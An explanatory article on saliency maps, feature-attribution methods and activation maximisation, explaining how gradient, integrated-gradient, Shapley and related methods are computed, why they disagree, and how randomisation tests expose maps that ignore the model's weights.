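# Why feature-importance explanations are unreliable and activation-maximisation pictures are hard to understand

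## What do feature-importance maps and activation maximisation compute?

A neural network that labels photographs uses millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell just by reading them why it labelled one picture a gazelle. Researchers have therefore built tools that turn part of the computation into something a person can look at. Feature-importance methods score each part of one input (each pixel, word or table column) by how much it mattered to the network's output. For an image, the scores form a second image called a feature-importance map, also known as a saliency map or an attribution. Activation maximisation instead synthesises a new input that activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. Researchers hope the resulting picture, called a visualisation, shows what that part responds to.

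Developers want such explanations for debugging. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used pictures of a network's intermediate layers to diagnose it and found designs that beat a leading classifier on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs. Auditors want to catch predictions that rest on the wrong evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, recount a well-known case in which a model distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Scientists hope to learn about a subject from a model trained on it. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* uses a feature-importance method to study what distinguishes one person's walk from another's. And where the law entitles someone to reasons for a decision, such as a refused loan,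 a score for each column of the application looks like a list of those reasons.

### Class scores, units and derivatives

A colour image is a list $x$ of numbers, three for each pixel. An image classifier is a function that takes $x$ and returns a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. Many classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function.

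The network computes the scores from the pixels in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, very often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A convolutional network applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image, so each layer produces a stack of grids, called channels. A unit is any part of the network whose response can be expressed as one number: a neuron, a channel averaged over its positions, a class score, or a learned direction (a weighted mixture of neurons). We write $a(x)$ for a unit's response to the image $x$.

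The derivative $\partial a/\partial x_i$ measures how fast the response changes as the $i$-th pixel value increases slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes this derivative for all the pixels in a single backward pass. Both kinds of explanation keep the weights fixed and let the image vary, the reverse of training, which adjusts the weights for fixed images.

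### One derivative, two kinds of picture

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built a feature-importance map and a visualisation from the same derivative. Their argument for the map begins with a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w_c^T x + b_c$, where the size of each weight plainly shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a straight-line approximation (the first-order Taylor expansion) holds:

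$$S_c(x) \approx w^T x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The gradient map gives the size of $w$ at each pixel, using the largest of the three colour values. It is meant to show which pixels need to change least to change the score most. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. They got 46.4% error, against 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike their network, had been trained for localisation. So the gradient carries information about where the object is, but this result doesn't show what the network relied on.

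Activation maximisation is older. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to know what units beyond the first layer compute. One could collect the real images that excite a unit most, but then someone must decide how many to keep and work out what they have in common. Erhan and colleagues pointed out that nothing confines the search to real images. In its general form the problem is

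$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,]$$

where $R$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes undesirable in some chosen respect and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Some limit is necessary, since otherwise the search could often raise the response for ever by making the pixel values larger. Erhan and colleagues fixed the overall magnitude of the image, its norm, at the average for their dataset. Simonyan and colleagues used the penalty $R(x) = \lVert x \rVert^2$, the sum of the squared pixel values.

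The search climbs the gradient:

1. Choose a unit and freeze the network's weights.
2. Start from an image of random pixels, or from a blank one.
3. Run the image through the network and compute $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$.
4. Backpropagate to get the derivative of that quantity with respect to every pixel.
5. Move every pixel a small step $\eta$ along its derivative: $x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \partial[a(x) - \lambda R(x)]/\partial x$.
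6. Repeat from step 3 until the response stops rising, or for a set number of rounds.

Very little of this has changed. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) run the loop for 1,000 rounds and apply it to vision transformers (image networks built on attention instead of convolution) as well as convolutional networks. They also repeat the 2013 paper's advice to maximise the raw class score instead of the softmax probability, since the probability of "bee" can rise merely because the scores of all the other classes fall.

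In the first experiments, Erhan and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide, and ran the search from nine random starting points for each unit. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because such a complicated function isn't guaranteed to have a single peak. With patches 20 pixels wide, the search no longer settled on one pattern. With full-sized photographs, the pictures also mostly look like noise to people unless the search uses strong penalties.

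For a unit that is linear in the pixels, the signed gradient map and the visualisation are the same picture at different brightness. If $a(x) = w^T x$, the gradient is $w$ at every image. With the squared penalty, gradient ascent stops where $w - 2\lambda x = 0$, which gives $x^* = w/(2\lambda)$, a scaled copy of $w$. In a deep network the derivative differs from image to image, so the two techniques give different pictures. A gradient map uses the derivative at one real photograph, whereas activation maximisation follows it for hundreds of steps and may end far from any photograph.

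### Variations on the gradient map

For a linear model one can ask how much each pixel contributed to the total, and the answer is its weight multiplied by its value. Gradient times input carries this over to deep networks:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input is meant to measure how much each pixel contributes to the score, whereas the plain gradient measures how sensitive the score is to that pixel. The multiplication has a side effect, which *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) illustrates with a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, every pixel of the ball gets zero importance, even when the classifier has recognised the ball correctly.

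Both of these methods fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the gradient assigns no importance to the only input there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of features (a black image, for instance), to the actual input:

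$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right|_{p(t)} dt, \qquad p(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, and $p(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input. In the example, with the baseline at 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in output from baseline to input. This property is called completeness and follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The method is meant to divide this change among the features. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

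Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the straight line is the only path that meets certain natural requirements. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four other sets of requirements, each of which only integrated gradients meets within a class of alternatives.

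SmoothGrad addresses a different complaint, the speckled look of gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the image, compute the gradient map $M_c$, repeat this $n$ times and take the average:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, which is meant to cancel fluctuations too local to mean anything. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that, with signed gradients, the average estimates the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, which is a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction.

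Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU lets the backward signal through only if its own input was positive on the forward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, add a second condition, that the signal $R$ arriving from the layer above must be positive too:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[x^{l} > 0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\cdot R^{l+1}$$

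The $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the condition in its brackets holds and zero otherwise, and $x^l$ is the input to the ReLU. The rule is meant to keep only what increases the unit's response. It produces much sharper pictures, but it discards every negative influence at every layer, and Springenberg and colleagues state that the result is not a true gradient.

Grad-CAM stops short of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work at the last convolutional layer, on the reasoning that its channels respond to things like object parts and still keep track of where those parts are. If $A^k$ is the grid of responses in channel $k$, with $Z$ positions, the method first averages the gradient of the class score over each grid and then uses the averages as weights:

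$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The map is meant to show roughly where the evidence for one class lies, and the final ReLU removes regions that count against that class. For an image with a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat and the map for "dog" covers the dog, whereas guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for both. But the map is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it is a 14-by-14 grid stretched to fit the photograph.

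Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the model's output as a quantity to hand back, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same at every layer. In their basic rule, neuron $k$ divides its relevance $R_k$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one put in:

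$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to $k$. Suppose $k$ has relevance 2 and receives 3 from one neuron and −1 from another. The first gets a relevance of 3 and the second gets −1, which again total 2. The intent is to split the score into evidence for the class (positive) and evidence against it (negative). Bach and colleagues present the method as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy, so "the" relevance map of an image depends on which rule the user picks.

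### Methods that only query the model

LIME and Shapley values can do without derivatives, and so work on models whose insides nobody can inspect. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, whose intent is to imitate the model near one input with a model simple enough to read. The procedure makes many altered copies of the input by switching parts of it off, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple model $g$, usually a linear one with few terms, to the results. Sarpong and Commey write the fit as

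$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $z$ lists which parts are on, $x_z$ is the altered copy, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The coefficients of $g^*$ are the importance scores.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the features are the players, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $d$ features in all, forming the set $N$, the score of feature $i$ is

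$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Feature $i$'s score is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all the orders in which the features can be added one at a time. This is meant to divide the output fairly among the features. For example, suppose a model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, and an absent input counts as 0. Adding the first input leaves the output at 0, and adding the second raises it to 1. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each scores ½.

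An exact calculation needs $v$ for every subset of features. With 20 features there are over a million subsets, and with the pixels of a photograph the calculation is infeasible. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) is a family of methods for computing or approximating the values. One of them, KernelSHAP, is LIME's regression with specific weights and no penalty. Someone still has to decide what "absent" means for a pixel or a person's age, just as a user of integrated gradients has to choose a baseline. These methods compute different quantities and often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

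### Faithful, stable, comprehensible

People who call an explanation good may mean that it is faithful, stable or comprehensible. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model computes its output, whether or not it looks sensible. It is stable if it stays nearly the same when something that should not matter changes. It is comprehensible if people can say what it shows and use it to predict what the unit or the model will do.

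The plain gradient can have the first property and lack the second. Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph in small steps towards a copy with noise too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for the pixel they tracked varied widely from step to step. Each gradient correctly described the model's slope at that exact image, but a nearly identical image gave a different one. Such maps are also hard to understand because many of the highlighted pixels look randomly scattered. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of the scatter was meaningless, but they allowed that the network might really depend on those pixels, in which case the map would be accurate.

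## Why do different methods give different answers about the same prediction?

Consider a credit model that reads two numbers, an applicant's years in the current job, $x_1$, and savings in some unit, $x_2$:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + 0.5\,x_2$$

Years in the job raise the score up to one year and have no effect after that. Savings raise it by half their value, without limit. An applicant with two years in the job and one unit of savings, the input (2, 1), scores 1.5. Correct calculations give several different accounts of how much each number mattered:

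| Calculation | Job, $x_1$ | Savings, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad, noise with standard deviation 1 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from baseline (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from baseline (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The job's part of the formula is the one-variable example from Sundararajan and colleagues, so its gradient is again zero. Researchers call this effect saturation. Yet an applicant with the same savings and no time in the job would score 0.5 instead of 1.5. The same problem occurs when the curve is only nearly flat. In Sarpong and Commey's example, $1 - e^{-5x}$, the output rises by 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. SmoothGrad recovers a little of the job's effect, because the noise pushes about 16% of the copies below one year, where the slope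 is 1. With half as much noise, only about 2% fall below one year.

Integrated gradients avoid saturation only if the path from the baseline crosses the region where the score was still rising. The baseline (0, 0) compares the applicant with someone who has no job history or savings, and job history accounts for 1 of the 1.5 points. The baseline (2, 0) is someone with the same job history and no savings, so savings account for the whole difference of 0.5. The baseline (1, 1) is someone with the same score, so there is no difference to divide. All three sets of attributions are true of the model, but without the baseline, a reader can't tell which comparison they describe.

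### Taking a feature away means putting something in its place

Users of LIME, Shapley values and occlusion (which covers part of an image and records how far the class score drops) all have to choose what replaces an absent feature. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three options: a fixed baseline value, values drawn at random from other records (the interventional or marginal rule), or values drawn only from records that match the features still present (the conditional rule).

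Shapley values depend on how unknown features are filled in. The interventional rule takes them from random records, and the conditional rule takes them from records that match the known features. The two rules give the same values when features are independent, but can give very different ones when features are correlated. Suppose two columns of a table always hold the same number, 0 or 1 equally often, and the model returns the first column and ignores the second. For the record (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the Shapley values must add up to ½. Under the interventional rule, knowing only the second column leaves the expected output at ½, because the first is filled in from random records. The first column therefore gets the whole ½ and the second gets 0. Under the conditional rule, knowing either column determines the other, so either one alone raises the expected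 output to 1. Each column gets ¼, even though the model ignores the second.

This seems to favour the interventional rule, but that rule's scores can depend on how the model behaves on records that never occur. If the model is changed to $x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$, the added term is zero on every real record, so nobody using the model would notice the change. The interventional rule, however, mixes columns from different records and so evaluates the model at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the added term is large. Its scores for (1, 1) become 5.5 and −5, while the conditional rule, which uses only real records, still gives ¼ and ¼.

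Experts disagree about which rule to use. Sarpong and Commey recount that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional rule for almost every use because they think the conditional rule confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional rule in risk management because the interventional rule tests the model on inputs that never occur in real data. Sundararajan and Najmi counted at least four different quantities called Shapley values for a model. TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees, has one setting that follows the splits the trees learned from their training data and another that applies the interventional rule. The interventional rule is the better choice for someone who wants to know how the model computes its output, though the scores may then reflect behaviour that no real applicant would trigger.

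Methods also differ in how they divide an effect that depends on two features together. In the earlier example, where the function was $x_1 x_2$, the input was (1, 1) and 0 stood for absence, each input's Shapley value was ½. Occlusion removes one input at a time. Removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the output. A method that adds one input alone to the baseline leaves the output at 0, so each input scores 0. All three methods replace missing inputs with 0. Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two methods of this kind replace missing inputs in the same way, any difference between their scores comes from interactions between features. Integrated gradients also require a choice of path from the baseline to the input. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each input ½, but a path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$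 gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1.

With images, the filling can itself look like evidence. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) studied a network that marks water in satellite radar images of floods. They covered patches of 8, 32 and 128 pixels across and tried five fillings, which were the channel's lowest value, the average of a class, a random constant based on the surroundings, a patch from another image, and the patch's own pixels in shuffled order. Water appears dark in radar images, so filling a patch with the lowest value makes it look like water. The different settings produced ambiguous and even contradictory maps. Larger patches got larger scores because they changed more of the image, and they did not separate narrow rivers from their banks. Random noise also affected the results, because the network consistently classified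 noisy regions as water.

### How often methods conflict, and what people do about it

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, began by asking 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies what they would count as a disagreement. All but one thought that raw scores from different methods could not be compared. Of the 25, 21 cared about which features ranked highest, 19 about whether a feature counted for or against the prediction, and 18 about the order of the top features. One data scientist had seen two explanations of a refused loan that differed on whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal.

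The researchers built six measures from these answers. Four compare the $k$ highest-scoring features in two explanations. The first gives the fraction of features that appear in both lists, and the next three count only the shared features that also have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The last two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features. One is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones, and the other is the fraction of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

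The researchers applied LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to four datasets. On COMPAS, a set of 4,937 criminal-risk records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants when the model was a neural network. Disagreement tended to be stronger on German Credit, which has 1,000 loan applicants and twenty features. On news sentences, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The researchers used enough samples that adding more did not change the explanations much, so sampling noise is an unlikely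 cause of the disagreement.

On tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which also measures sensitivity, and gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, which also measures contribution. The gradient consistently disagreed with both contribution methods. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows why contribution methods tend to resemble one another. It considers methods that satisfy completeness, give a score of zero to any feature that never affects the output, and have scores that add up when models are added together. For a smooth model, the scores of any such method equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a continuity condition, the model's curvature limits the size of that remainder. A linear model has no curvature, so all these methods give it the same scores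 if they share a baseline. This fits Krishna and colleagues' finding that disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than for logistic regression.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. For each pair of methods, the study used the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best. Even so, participants judged in 68% of responses that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7%. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with their own intuition (32%), and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Intuition is a poor guide for an audit, because an audit is meant to find cases where the model's reasons are not sensible.

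Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring how faithful the explanations were. The study was small, but later papers sometimes make it sound larger. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a "large practitioner study" in which 84% of users encountered conflicting explanations, but that figure represents 21 of the 25 people interviewed.

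### A change of encoding that leaves the output alone

A single method can also disagree with itself. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. If $m$ is the shift, the only change the network needs is a new bias in the first layer, $b - w^T m$ in place of $b$:

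$$w^T(x + m) + (b - w^T m) = w^T x + b$$

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the two networks have the same outputs and the same gradients.

Gradient maps and guided backpropagation were identical for the two networks. Gradient times input differed, because it multiplies the same gradient by a different pixel value. In the credit example, if the bank subtracted 1 from everyone's savings and adjusted the model to match, the applicant's savings would become 0, and gradient times input would give them a score of 0 instead of 0.5. Layer-wise relevance propagation in its basic form also changed, because it implicitly uses zero as its baseline. Integrated gradients changed when the baseline was the number zero, which means black in one encoding and white in the other, but not when it was the darkest value in the data. SmoothGrad changed only when the method it was averaging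 did.

The researchers then shifted the images by a picture instead of a single number. They chose a hand-drawn cat as the map they wanted, $\hat{s}$, and solved for the shift that would make gradient times input produce it for one particular digit:

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f/\partial x} - x$$

They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The network's output did not change, but a cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, relevance propagation, and integrated gradients with either baseline. Of the contribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from the covariance of the data, resisted the manipulation.

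Integrated gradients fails here because the baseline stays fixed while the data shift. If the user shifts the baseline by the same amount, $x - x'$ stays the same and so does the map. In the cat example, that would mean adding the cat to the black image, which only someone who knew about the shift would think to do. Gradient times input has no baseline to adjust. The problem also arises without a deliberate attack. A model can compensate for the conversion of a temperature column from Celsius to kelvin, but the column's gradient-times-input score will change. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data can remove the effect of a known shift, but that this is not a general solution.

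### When disagreement is evidence of error

Sarpong and Commey reply that much of this disagreement is no failure at all. In their 2026 survey, they argue that every method defines importance through choices about the baseline, the removal rule, the path or the way it samples altered inputs. Methods that make different choices compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. On this view, disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share those choices. Dependence on the baseline is likewise correct behaviour, and becomes a fault only when researchers leave the baseline out or present their scores as the only possible ones. They propose a procedure for investigating a conflict:

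1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same kind of feature. A pixel that raises every class score equally has an effect on the class score but none on the softmax probability.
2. Compare the removal rules and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it with more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on all these points and still conflict.

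They also propose a ten-item reporting checklist, which they do not present as an agreed standard. It covers the model and output, the features and how the map displays them, the baseline, the removal rule, the path or sampling design, the mathematical properties the method satisfies, the number of samples and random seeds, the result of a randomisation test, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known failures that might apply.

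The argument accounts for every conflict in the credit table, and for the failure of integrated gradients in the cat experiment.

Two methods can share an output, a baseline and a removal rule and still disagree. On the product $x_1 x_2$, occlusion can give 1 where Shapley values give ½, because they treat interactions differently. A user who compared only baselines and removal rules would miss this difference, but the checklist would reveal it because it also covers which combinations of features each method tried. If two methods share every choice, they define the same quantity, so any remaining difference must come from approximation or a bug. Such a disagreement helps to check the software, but it can't show which definition suits the user's question. A refused applicant still needs to know who they are being compared with, and impossibility theorems rule out a method that meets every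 reasonable demand.

For the same reason, agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool that compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, treats agreement among them as a practical sign of robustness and conflict as a prompt to investigate. Conflicts are worth investigating, but KernelSHAP uses sampling to estimate what TreeSHAP, in its interventional setting, computes exactly, so agreement between those two mostly confirms that the sampling worked. In the credit example, integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign zero importance to the job and the savings when the baseline is (1, 1).

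*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree, with the developer controlling how much they disagree. This produces a different model, so it can't determine what an existing model does. Herbinger and colleagues instead split the data into regions where the methods agree more closely. One of their examples contains the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is 1 or −1 equally often. A method that averages the effect of $x_1$ over all records gives zero, while one that counts interactions in full gives $3x_1x_2$. Within the records where $x_2 = 1$ both methods give $3x_1$, and within the rest both give $-3x_1$. The user learns that increasing $x_1$ raises the output in the first group and lowers it in the second, which the score of zero had hidden.

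For published maps, the reply helps only if the authors stated their choices. Schlegel and Hänsch cite a complaint by Mamalakis and colleagues that geoscientists often overlook the choice of baseline. Practitioners in the study by Krishna and colleagues mentioned ease of implementation, recent publication and well-documented software among their rules of thumb. Practitioners who follow such rules may simply use the software's default settings. According to Sarpong and Commey, many implementations use a baseline of zero, and replacing it with the average input can reverse the sign of most features' scores. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that tests that rank methods by deleting or inserting features also depend on the baseline. A lender who wanted to keep job history out of an explanation could choose the baseline (2, 0) and truthfully report that job history had contributed nothing.

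## Do the maps depend on what the model has learned?

Two methods can agree about a prediction and both be wrong about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a more direct check, damaging the model to see whether the map changes. Replacing the learned weights with random numbers makes the predictions worthless, so a map that explained the old predictions should look different. If it looks the same, it can't have depended on the weights. Such randomisation tests are now routine, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes weight randomisation among its tests of faithfulness.

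### Three ways to damage a network

The best-known version works from the top of the network down:

1. Compute the map for a test image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with small random numbers.
3. Compute the map again for the same image and measure how much it resembles the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well and repeat step 3, until no learned weights remain.

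A variation randomises a single layer and leaves the others as trained, to find out how much the map depends on that layer.

In the remaining test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2, and trained new networks of the same design. Large networks can memorise even random labels, and these reached over 95% accuracy on their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a map stays the same when the network has learned random labels, it can't be explaining how images relate to their true labels.

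Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and on two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected. Each small network was trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation between the pixel scores, once with the signs and once with absolute values. For ImageNet they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each picture.

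Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Both changed as the layers lost their weights, and both changed with the shuffled labels, as did SmoothGrad.

Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, both failed. On every network, their maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with entirely random weights. When a network was trained on shuffled labels, the maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

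Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. With several blocks of Inception v3 randomised, the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible, and the absolute scores correlated strongly with the originals. But when the signs were included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

### Why the outline survives

An edge detector is a classical image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness, using no model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the maps and found a striking resemblance, closest for guided backpropagation and its variants. An edge drawing of a photograph shows visual prominence, meaning how much a region stands out in the image, regardless of what the model does. It still seems to highlight the right thing because objects have edges.

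Convolution alone can produce such a drawing. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network that applies one 3-by-3 filter $w$ everywhere, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient of its output $\ell$ at an interior pixel is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 for a ReLU that is on and 0 for one that is off. The gradient therefore depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are on. Across a uniform area the pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, even if the filter is random.

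Another reason integrated gradients and gradient times input preserve the image is that they multiply the gradient by a factor that comes from the pixel itself. Randomising the weights turns the gradient into noise but doesn't change this factor. When the baseline is black, black pixels score zero in every network, like the black ball in the SmoothGrad example, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black.

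The first version of the experiments, a workshop paper called *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random and trained networks give similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in a response whose title begins *A Note about*, repeated the measurement for integrated gradients on 50 digits. The correlation between the maps' absolute scores stayed near 1.0 because the maps had so many zeros in common. It fell to about 0.4 when they counted only pixels that were not black, which is the correlation one gets by multiplying the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs, it fell to 0.0. Integrated gradients therefore do depend on the weights, but much of that dependence is in the signs, which many displays discard by showing absolute values. Sundararajan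 and Taly, who helped to invent the method, added that this did not show that the maps were trustworthy.

Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, so its failure needs another explanation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found one in the rule that discards negative signals on the way back. They analysed a network with a layer of $N$ random filters $w_i$, followed by ReLUs and random weights $v_i$ leading to a class score. For one patch $y$ of the image, the map is proportional to

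$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(v_i)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[\,w_i^T y > 0\,]$$

Here $h(v) = v$ for the plain gradient and $h(v) = \max(v, 0)$ for guided backpropagation. The last factor keeps only the filters that respond to the patch, which are those that point to the same side as $y$. When many such filters are averaged, their sideways components cancel and the result points along $y$ itself. In the plain gradient, positive and negative values of $v_i$ are equally common, so the average cancels too and only noise remains. Guided backpropagation keeps just the positive values. As $N$ grows, its sum approaches

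$$\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the random weights. That is a copy of the patch at a different brightness, and the copies together approximately rebuild the image, whichever class the map was supposed to explain. For 3-by-3 colour filters, about a thousand are enough for a good copy.

In a trained network the recovery is only partial. Nie and colleagues found that the convolutional layers of VGG-16, a widely used network, filter out some patches, such as those without edges, while guided backpropagation redraws the rest. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, switching to a different class changed the gradient map far more than the guided backpropagation map. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it a busby, a kind of fur hat. This changed the gradient map greatly but hardly changed the guided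 backpropagation map.

In networks that mixed trained and random layers, randomising the fully connected layers at the top made almost no difference to the guided backpropagation map, but randomising an early convolutional layer blurred the map or brought the background back. The maps therefore depend on the weights that determine which parts of the image get through the early layers, and hardly at all on the weights that turn those parts into a class.

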